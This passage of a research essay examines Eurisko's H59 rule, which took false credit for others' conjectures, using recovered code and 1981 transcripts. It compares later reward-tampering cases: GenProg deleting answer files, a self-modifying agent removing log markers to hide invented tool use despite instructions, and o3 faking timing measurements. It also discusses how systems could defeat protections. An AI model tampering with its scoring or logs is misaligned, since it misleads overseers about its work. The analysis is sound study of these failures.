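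A complete ban on writing to the lists of discoverers would not work either, because something has to record discoveries. The simplest arrangement is for the control loop to record them instead of the heuristics, since it already noted the new units each rule had created. When a rule finished, protected code would enter that rule's name on any conjectures it had produced, and H59 would be unable to add its own.

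Checking the entries afterwards is hard because one false entry can lead to others. Lenat gave the IsA slot an inverse, Examples. When the program adds X to the IsA slot of Y, it also adds Y to the Examples slot of X. If the list of discoverers had a similar inverse, H59's false entry would have caused Eurisko to add the conjecture to H59's record of discoveries. A check that compared the two records would have found that they agreed. To detect the false entry, a check would have to use a record that the entry did not update, such as the time at which each rule had run.

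Everitt and colleagues give a theoretical version of this check. They consider reward functions that depend on the whole history of actions and observations rather than on the latest observation. Suppose that Eurisko's history contained two entries for one night:

1. Rule A ran and created conjecture C, rated 800.
2. H59 ran and added "H59" to the discoverers of C.

A scorer that reads only the current list of discoverers credits both heuristics. One that reads the history can reward A alone, because the history shows that the other heuristic only added its name. Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, which they admit is of little practical use because a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. They want a function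 that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which is much harder to build.

The proof also assumes that the history is accurate. In the model, an agent can add to the history only by acting, whereas Eurisko's rules could edit the records of what had happened.

An accurate history, in turn, does not prevent tampering with the scorer. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function cannot punish an agent after the agent has replaced it. A secure version of Eurisko would therefore have needed both a scorer that the rules could not change and a history that they could not rewrite. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reinforcement learning, where they combine separate design principles to remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

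Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens still needs to know where the real ones are in order to plan, so its beliefs may stay accurate when its view does not. Eurisko's nearest equivalent to a belief would have been a conclusion drawn from all its records together, and those records might have shown that H59 ran only after each conjecture existed. But if the scorer does not interpret beliefs correctly, the agent may be able to game it by entering belief states that the scorer misinterprets.

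Even perfect protection of the scorer would have left Eurisko open to ordinary gaming. A hypothetical heuristic, H59b, could take each strong conjecture, change a trivial detail and propose the result as new. In the earlier worked example, ten ordinary rules make 20 strong conjectures a night. H59b could make 20 near-copies, and the protected records would correctly list it as the discoverer of all of them. If the program rated the copies as highly as the originals, H59b would gain 200 points a night, as H59 did. Preventing this would require a better test of whether a conjecture is new and interesting, which protection cannot provide.

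Lenat thought that a field suited to automated discovery needed such tests, either simulated or carried out directly. He gave exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, as a field that fails this condition. A human expert answering questions could sometimes stand in for the experiment, though never quite as well. In chip design, Eurisko generated a device, worked out what it did, compared that with functions it knew and then evaluated the result. A rule could list itself as the creator of a bad device, but that would not have made the device work. The only way to test a heuristic for finding heuristics was to use it for a while and see what it led to, and this depended on the records of credit.

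### Locks, accidents and planners

Yampolskiy expects a hidden or hard-wired reward function to work for early systems and for any system less capable than humans, but he thinks it would probably backfire in a superintelligent one. Such a system might break the protection or get a third party to do it. If it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them. He adds that a system may be less capable without access to its own reward function, which resembles Miller and Drexler's objection that Lenat's patch froze part of Eurisko.

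He also considers letting an agent edit its reward function and restoring the original at regular intervals. The agent could make the same edit again after each reset. If the function resets every hour and the edit takes a minute, the agent spends 59 minutes of each hour with the function it prefers.

Omohundro is even more pessimistic about barriers. He says that if a system's goals favour changing itself, it will treat any obstacle as a problem to solve. If it cannot edit its own code, it may build another program to do what it cannot, or add a new layer on top of the protected one. He compares blocking these routes to playing whack-a-mole.

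Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko's rules could do this. New rules arose mostly as changes to old ones, so a safeguard had to resist accidents. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new heuristics happens to disable a particular check. The chance that at least one of 300 heuristics does so is:

1 − (999/1000)^300 ≈ 0.26

If one heuristic has to disable two independent checks, the chance that it does so by accident falls to about 0.03%. A second check therefore protects very well against accidents, as long as disabling only one check brings no reward. If it does, the program may keep the rule that disabled the first check, and a later variant needs to disable only the other. These odds would not protect against a system that plans, as Omohundro imagines, because it would treat disabling the second check as another step in its plan.

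### GenProg and the missing answers

GenProg, the repair program that passed a sorting test by making a program output an empty list, also provides an early case of tampering. It makes random changes to a faulty program, tests the variants and uses the best ones to make more. In an episode described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the test compared each variant's output with the correct output stored in files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One variant had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when it had nothing to compare.

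The test code was intact throughout, so protecting it alone would not have helped. Deleting the reference files differed somewhat from what H59 did, because those files defined the right answer and so were part of the standard rather than evidence about any one variant. Everitt and colleagues model a reward function as a fixed formula with adjustable settings. In their terms, the variant changed the settings, which is reward function tampering even though the scoring code did not change.

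Lehman and colleagues report that the GenProg variant's rivals also received perfect scores, whereas H59 raised only its own rating. H59 stood out because its rating was near the maximum and those of other rules were not. A researcher looking only for an unusually successful variant would have missed the GenProg case, because the rivals scored just as well.

### An agent that rewrote its own logging

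The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to Eurisko, because it rewrites its own code. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent proposes changes to itself, the system tests each new version on programming tasks, and an archive keeps earlier versions that later ones can build on. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

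In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a tendency to invent tool use, such as claiming to have run tests that it had not run. They checked for this using special markers in the log of the agent's activity. Although they had told the system to leave the markers alone, one version of the agent scored well by removing the logging of the markers, so the check no longer detected the invented tool use.

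This is input tampering, and it is the later case closest to H59. H59 added a false entry and the agent left out true ones, but in both cases the scoring code ran as written on a record that the program under test had altered. Protecting the check would not have been enough, because the agent's own code wrote the log. Something outside the agent would have had to write it, just as Eurisko would have needed the control loop, rather than the heuristics, to write the lists of discoverers.

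The comparison has limits. The agent used a language model to plan and write its changes, and the researchers had given it an explicit target and prohibition. Lenat reports no instruction that H59 disobeyed. The false log also raised the score of a whole version of the agent, while H59 was one rule among many, and its gain made Eurisko's other ratings less reliable.

### Cheating in evaluations of trained models

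METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found tampering by models that had no access to their own code. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the gap arose partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. In one case, the model had to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the time measurement, so the program appeared fast whatever its real speed.

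The interference with the clock is another case of input tampering, because the scorer correctly rewarded a short time but the time was false. Yampolskiy suggests hiding the reward function. The gap between the two sets of tasks is consistent with the idea that hiding the scorer reduces cheating, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect.

Cheating can make a measurement ambiguous. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

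To see how one set of results can support such different figures, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 / 70 ≈ 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70 / 100 = 70% |

Tasks of this length are longer than the model's time horizon under the strictest treatment but within it under the other two. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small difference in those rates can change the horizon by many hours.

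For each treatment, somebody first has to find the cheating attempts. Lenat did this for H59 by monitoring one rule that had made him curious. An organisation that evaluates many models on many tasks has to examine far more attempts, including those with unremarkable scores, and any cheating it misses counts as a success.

The models in METR's tests also differ from H59 in how they came to cheat. Their developers trained them to complete tasks, and the models could read the instructions and the scoring code and choose an approach during the attempt. Everitt and colleagues would say that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and that tampering would increase its observed reward. Both conditions held for H59, since it could write to the lists and its Worth rose when it did. But in Lenat's account, H59 had only one action and no way to consider alternatives.

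## What the surviving code and logs can show

All these readings depend on H59 having behaved as Lenat described. Choosing between them also depends on whether something in Eurisko favoured rules that took credit, or whether one arose by chance and the scoring then rewarded it.

### The case for doubt

The H59 story depends on Lenat's own account. He ran the program and explained the rule, but published neither the rule nor a log of the run. Johnson had interviewed him, so Johnson's version may only repeat that account. In his morning reviews, Lenat also chose which machine-made rules to keep, so the surviving rules partly reflect his taste.

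Lenat had been imprecise about technical details before. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* was partly a reply to critics of AM, and *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* traces some of their misunderstandings to the informal pseudocode he had used to describe it. According to White_Flame, colleagues at Stanford could use AM, but he kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy of either program.

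On the other hand, the story does not flatter Lenat, since his program gives almost its highest rating to a worthless rule and he gets excited about it. He includes the rule's number and approximate score, which an invented anecdote would not need. He also writes that "we" examined and monitored H59, so a colleague may have seen it too, though Lenat often uses "we" for work he did himself.

### The recovered files

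Nobody outside Lenat's circle could check these claims for about forty years. In November 2023, White_Flame reread Lenat's thesis, which names the four computer files that made up AM. A search for those names led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there had been password-protected until his death earlier that year. They include AM, Eurisko, material on the war game and Lenat's index, but the Eurisko files are less neatly separated than those for AM.

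White_Flame put a copy of Eurisko on GitHub and reports that another user, seveno4, got it running "with almost no changes". It runs in Medley, a revived version of the Interlisp system that Lenat used. Seveno4's copy includes instructions for compiling it, starting it and setting how much it prints, from 0 to 100.

Neither White_Flame's account nor these instructions mention H59, the code that changed Worth or a protected section. A text search of the source would be a sensible start, but finding no H59 would prove little, because a machine-made rule would be in the files only if Lenat had saved it from the running program's memory. The protected section should be easier to find because Lenat and his colleagues wrote it by hand, but its absence could mean that the copy is older than the patch, which Lenat may have added at any time up to October 1982.

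The archive also holds transcripts of Eurisko runs. Lenat (1981) saved one from a run that began at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March 1981, and another (Lenat, 1981) dates from the afternoon of 24 March. In both, Eurisko prints its name with the date February 1981.

H59 does not appear in the first 118 tasks of the earlier run or the first 69 of the later one, but H12 does. Eurisko learned not to replace AND with OR from H12′, a faulty copy of H12. Lenat writes that H12 had succeeded many times before Eurisko copied it, but on 20 March the program had no record of ever using H12. Either that episode happened after 20 March or the program had lost its earlier records.

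The run on 20 March also shows that a person could intervene partway through. It stopped during task 118, and somebody opened H12 and another rule, H2, in an editor before continuing it. Lenat's published account mentions his morning reviews but not edits in the middle of a run.

### Rules that wrote their own credit

In the 20 March transcript, each task carries a list headed CreditTo, which names the heuristics that proposed it:

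| Task | Rating | Credit to |
|---|---|---|
| Find examples of perfect squares | 825 | H7 |
| Find cases where squaring has been applied | 824 | H10 |
| Make specialised versions of H1 | 703 | H1 |
| Make one by changing what H1 adds to the agenda | 678 | H5, H1 |

H1 proposed making specialised versions of itself, and H5 then chose which part to change. H5 put its own name in front of H1's on the list, so both would get credit for the result.

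The heuristics' own code, not the control loop, wrote these names. Eurisko printed the part of H1 that adds tasks to the agenda, and that code contains an instruction to put "H1" in the CreditTo list. The same lines set the task's rating by averaging H1's Worth with that of the concept to be worked on, so a higher Worth for H1 raised the ratings of the tasks it proposed.

This makes the account of H59 much more plausible. In March 1981, rules routinely signed their work, and the program relied on each rule to sign only its own. H59 needed only to sign work that wasn't its own, which took no new ability.

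Credit could also go to the wrong rule without any trick. When Eurisko changed the agenda code in a copy of H1, it printed a message that it had replaced "H1" with "H1-1", the name of another copy. But the code it then printed still credited H1. If the program ran the code as printed, H1 would have received credit for every task this copy proposed.

Eurisko made another such swap in the code that H1 used to propose conjectures, and this time the printed code contains the new name. The code set a conjecture's Worth to the average of two numbers. The first measured how close the share of good results was to a tenth, and the second was the average Worth of the rule and the concept. In the new copy, H1-3, the second number used the Worth of H1-2 instead of H1.

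An example with invented values shows what such a swap could do. Suppose that the first number is 600, the concept has a Worth of 700 and the rule named in the code also has 700. The conjecture's Worth is:

(600 + (700 + 700) / 2) / 2 = 650

If the code named a rule with a Worth of 999 instead, the result would be 724 after the program dropped the fraction, even though the conjecture would be no better.

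On 29 March, Eurisko made a swap of this kind in a credit instruction. It copied H5 and, in the line that assigns credit for new tasks, replaced "H5" with "H5-1", the name of an existing copy. H5-1 stood to receive credit for tasks it had no part in. This is a much weaker case than H59, because H5-1 did nothing to bring it about, but it shows that Eurisko's random editing could produce a false credit line.

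Lenat's account has H59 adding itself to a conjecture's list of discoverers, but the code H1 used to propose a conjecture wrote a description, a label and a Worth, and did not create such a list. Perhaps the general routine for creating units added one, or Lenat introduced such lists later. He may also have been describing a slot called Creditors, which the program used to find the rules behind a new unit. If both conjectures and concepts had that slot, it would explain why he and Johnson disagree about what the rule added its name to.

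H2, one of the rules opened in the editor, relied on that slot. When a task had produced new units, H2 looked up the rules credited with them and identified any whose products had all gone unused. If such a rule's Worth was 175 or less, H2 deleted it after other heuristics had a chance to learn from the failure. Eurisko could therefore remove unproductive rules, but H2 checked only the credited ones, and H59's Worth, near 999, was too high for H2 to delete it.

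### What Eurisko meant by "trash"

Early in both runs, before it had made any copies of H1, Eurisko printed that some specialisations of H1 were valuable, "but over four-fifths are trash". Because of this timing, the message is not evidence about the quality of machine-made rules.

In the code, H1 acted on a rule or operation when at least one result of applying it had a high Worth but fewer than a fifth did, and it printed this fixed message each time. In these runs H1 was applying the test to itself, so the rubbish was things that H1 had led to in the past.

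The copies were mostly poor, judging by how Eurisko made them. It chose a slot, often at random, then deleted some words, changed a number or replaced one term with a related one. On 20 March it made five copies of H1. One had a shorter label, which had no effect on what the rule did, and another changed only the verbosity level at which the program printed a message. On 24 March it made six copies. One lost half the words of its English description, another differed only in having a lower Worth, and a third was only moved to a different category of rule. In each run the other three copies had edits to working code, but when Eurisko later reviewed its new rules, it had no record that any of those it examined had been used.

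Lenat reports that new concepts were very often equivalent to old ones, and these runs support this. By 29 March a rule called H19 was deleting copies that differed from an existing unit only in minor slots.

A sceptic could doubt that a program which mangles its own labels was capable of inventing a rule as neat as H59. But H1 already had the two parts H59 needed, a test for high Worth and an instruction to write its own name in a list of credits. Turning H1 into H59 would still have taken several changes, because the test would have to apply to other rules' conjectures and the name would have to go on them. None of the edits in these runs combined parts in that way.

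### Ratings that copies inherited

The runs also show how Eurisko rated a rule before it had done anything. After making a new unit, the program proposed to look for examples or uses of it. Heuristic H4 made this proposal, and the rating of the task seems to have been the average of H4's Worth and the new unit's. Lenat does not print H4's Worth for 24 March, but a value of 701 reproduces the ratings of three tasks:

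| New unit | Its Worth | Average with 701 | Rating of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of H1 | 535 | 618 | 618 |
| A copy of the Abbrev slot's unit | 114 | 407.5 | 407 |
| A copy of the English slot's unit | 97 | 399 | 399 |

In these three cases, Eurisko had randomly replaced the Worth itself, changing it from 711 to 535 in the copy of H1. The other copies of H1 had ratings of 705 or 706. Working backwards from those ratings gives each copy a Worth of about 709 to 711, the same as H1's. New rules therefore seem to have inherited the Worth of the rule they came from.

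If copies still inherited the original rule's rating when H59 appeared, any copy of H59 would have started near 999, even if copying had broken its trick. Its rating would have fallen only when it failed, whereas a copy of a lower-rated rule would have had to succeed to reach a similar rating. Such inheritance makes Eurisko more like the population of competing rules that Miller and Drexler described, but Lenat does not report that Eurisko copied H59.

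A random edit could also raise a rating. Edits that specialised a rule lowered its Worth, and edits that generalised it raised it. On 29 March Eurisko generalised H19 by changing its Worth from 150 to 814 in a copy, then destroyed the copy because nothing important about it was new. Such a jump might have lasted before H19 existed, or in a copy that also differed in a slot more important than Worth. A high Worth therefore does not prove that a rule had taken credit. Lenat's claim about H59 depends on his having watched it sign conjectures, not on its score.

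### Counting the same reason twice

A comparison of the two runs reveals another weakness in the ratings. Both began with the same attempt to find perfect squares, and Eurisko gave it 825 points both times. It then got stuck, because it had no examples of squaring, and proposed to collect some. On 24 March it recorded the reason for this twice, word for word:

| Task | 20 March, reason given once | 24 March, same reason given twice |
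|---|---|---|
| Collect examples of squaring | 824 | 924 |
| Go back to perfect squares | 412 | 512 |

In both cases the repeat added exactly 100 points. Lenat may have changed the program between the two dates, but other tasks on 24 March follow the same pattern. A proposal to change one slot of the unit for English had one reason and was rated 424, while a similar proposal with the same reason listed twice was rated 523.

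The clearest case is the rule H5. On 24 March, Eurisko printed the message about trash six times in a row for H5, each time as a separate conjecture. The task of specialising H5 then had 16 reasons and a rating of 1000, the maximum.

The program added up entries without checking whether each one stood for anything new, which is the kind of error that H59 exploited. Here the error affected a task's rating, not a rule's Worth, and no rule gained credit by deceit. This is still an example, in a log from the time, of a rating that reached the top for a bad reason.

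### When H59 appeared

Lenat does not date H59, but its number may indicate roughly when it was created. The energy gun's unit dates from 4 June 1981, and the hand-written war game rules H61, H62 and H63 must have existed before the tournament on the July 4 weekend. If the rules were numbered in the order they were created, H59 is older than those three.

The transcripts suggest that H59 dates from no earlier than the end of March 1981. The highest-numbered rule that came up on 20 March was H12, and by 29 March the series had reached H19. Together, the dates put H59 between the end of March and early July, probably before the war game work was far along. H65, the rule for simulating electric charge in chip designs, has a later number, which fits Lenat's description of the chip work as more recent.

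In March, Eurisko named machine-made rules after their parents, as in H1-1 and H5-2, while rules that people had typed in had plain numbers. Lenat describes H59 as machine-made, so he or the program must have given it its own number, perhaps because it had done so well. If Lenat numbered promising rules only when he noticed them, the number reflects when he noticed H59, not when Eurisko made it.

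The other difficulty is that Lenat calls H59 one of the first heuristics Eurisko made, but he also says it had made more than 300 by April 1981, and copies of H1 were appearing in March. A rule from May would hardly have been one of the first, unless he meant the first worthwhile ones or the first in a new version of the program.

H59 may instead come from a version older than February 1981 that had its own numbering. Lenat writes that he gave Eurisko fifty heuristics for mathematics, its first field. If these were H1 to H50, H59 would have been among the first nine rules added after them, which fits his description well. In that case, the war game numbers could not be used to date H59.

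If the rule dates from spring 1981, the relevant records are transcripts from after 29 March. These may be scarce, because the war game ran on Xerox machines and the surviving March runs were on a shared Stanford computer. If the rule is older, the relevant records are the files from before February 1981.

### Chance or selection

The transcripts make it plausible that H59 arose by chance. Eurisko edited rules at random, sometimes swapping one rule's name for another's, and it used those names to assign credit. Lenat reports only one rule of H59's kind, which is what chance would produce if such rules were rare.

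The surviving code and logs also show why a credit-taking rule would have done well once it had begun to collect credit. Its rating would have risen, H2 would have left it alone, and any copies would have inherited the rating.

It is less clear whether Eurisko also favoured the steps that led to such a rule. In the copy of H5, the edit was in one rule but another, H5-1, benefited, so rewarding H5-1 would not have led the program to make more rules with that edit. Selection could build up credit-taking gradually only if a rule benefited from a change to its own code, which means it had to write its own name.

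Some copies of H1 continued to credit H1. A rule copied this way would gain credit through its copies, and Eurisko tended to copy rules that had done well. This would have favoured established rules over their offspring without anyone intending it. The transcripts do not show how much credit was transferred this way, since Eurisko could not find any uses for the copies it examined.

### A rerun that would answer both questions

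Because Eurisko runs again, an experiment could replace much of this inference. Somebody could write a rule that adds its own name to each new conjecture with a high Worth, put it into the program, and track the rule's rating overnight. If the rating climbed towards 999, H59 could have behaved as Lenat reported. If it did not move, either the recovered version scores rules differently from the one Lenat was running or his explanation was wrong.

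The longer version would let Eurisko make its own rules from the same starting set, with nobody deleting or rewarding any of them. It would need four settings:

| | Protected code off | Protected code on |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit raises Worth** | Eurisko as it was when H59 appeared | Whether Lenat's remedy worked |
| **Credit has no effect on Worth** | How often credit-taking arises by chance | Whether the protection itself changes which rules appear |

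In each setting, the researcher would count the credit-taking rules, meaning those whose names are on units they had no part in making. This requires a record that Eurisko cannot edit, such as a file outside Medley listing which rule was running when each unit appeared. Mislabelled copies would need a separate count, because the rule that benefits from the false credit is not the one that wrote it.

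If credit-taking rules first appeared equally often whether or not credit raised Worth, but lasted longer and had more copies when it did, they arose by chance and the scoring then rewarded them. If they also appeared more often when credit raised Worth, Eurisko's search favoured them, for example by copying rules that already collected credit for other rules' work.

One run per setting would not be enough. The runs of 20 and 24 March began in the same way and soon diverged, because Eurisko picked different slots to change. Suppose that 1 new heuristic in 300 takes credit and that each run makes 300. The chance that a run contains at least one is:

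1 − (299/300)^300 ≈ 0.63

About 13 of twenty runs would then produce a case. If none did, a case could still occur in as many as 14% of runs, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Ruling out a rare accident would therefore take far more than twenty runs.

Eurisko limited tasks by time and preferred faster rules, so on a modern computer it would get much further within each limit than it did in 1981. The researcher would have to shorten the limits in proportion or measure them in steps instead of seconds. Unattended runs may also stop, as the one on 20 March did, or settle into the idle state that Lenat described, according to Yampolskiy. The researcher could restart the program from its last saved state and record each stop, but should not edit the rules, since that would bring back the human pruning that the experiment is meant to remove.

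The protected code is the hardest part to reproduce. If it is not in the recovered files, somebody will have to write it from Lenat's one-sentence description. Testing one version that protects only the scoring code and another that also protects the lists of credit would show which could have stopped H59.
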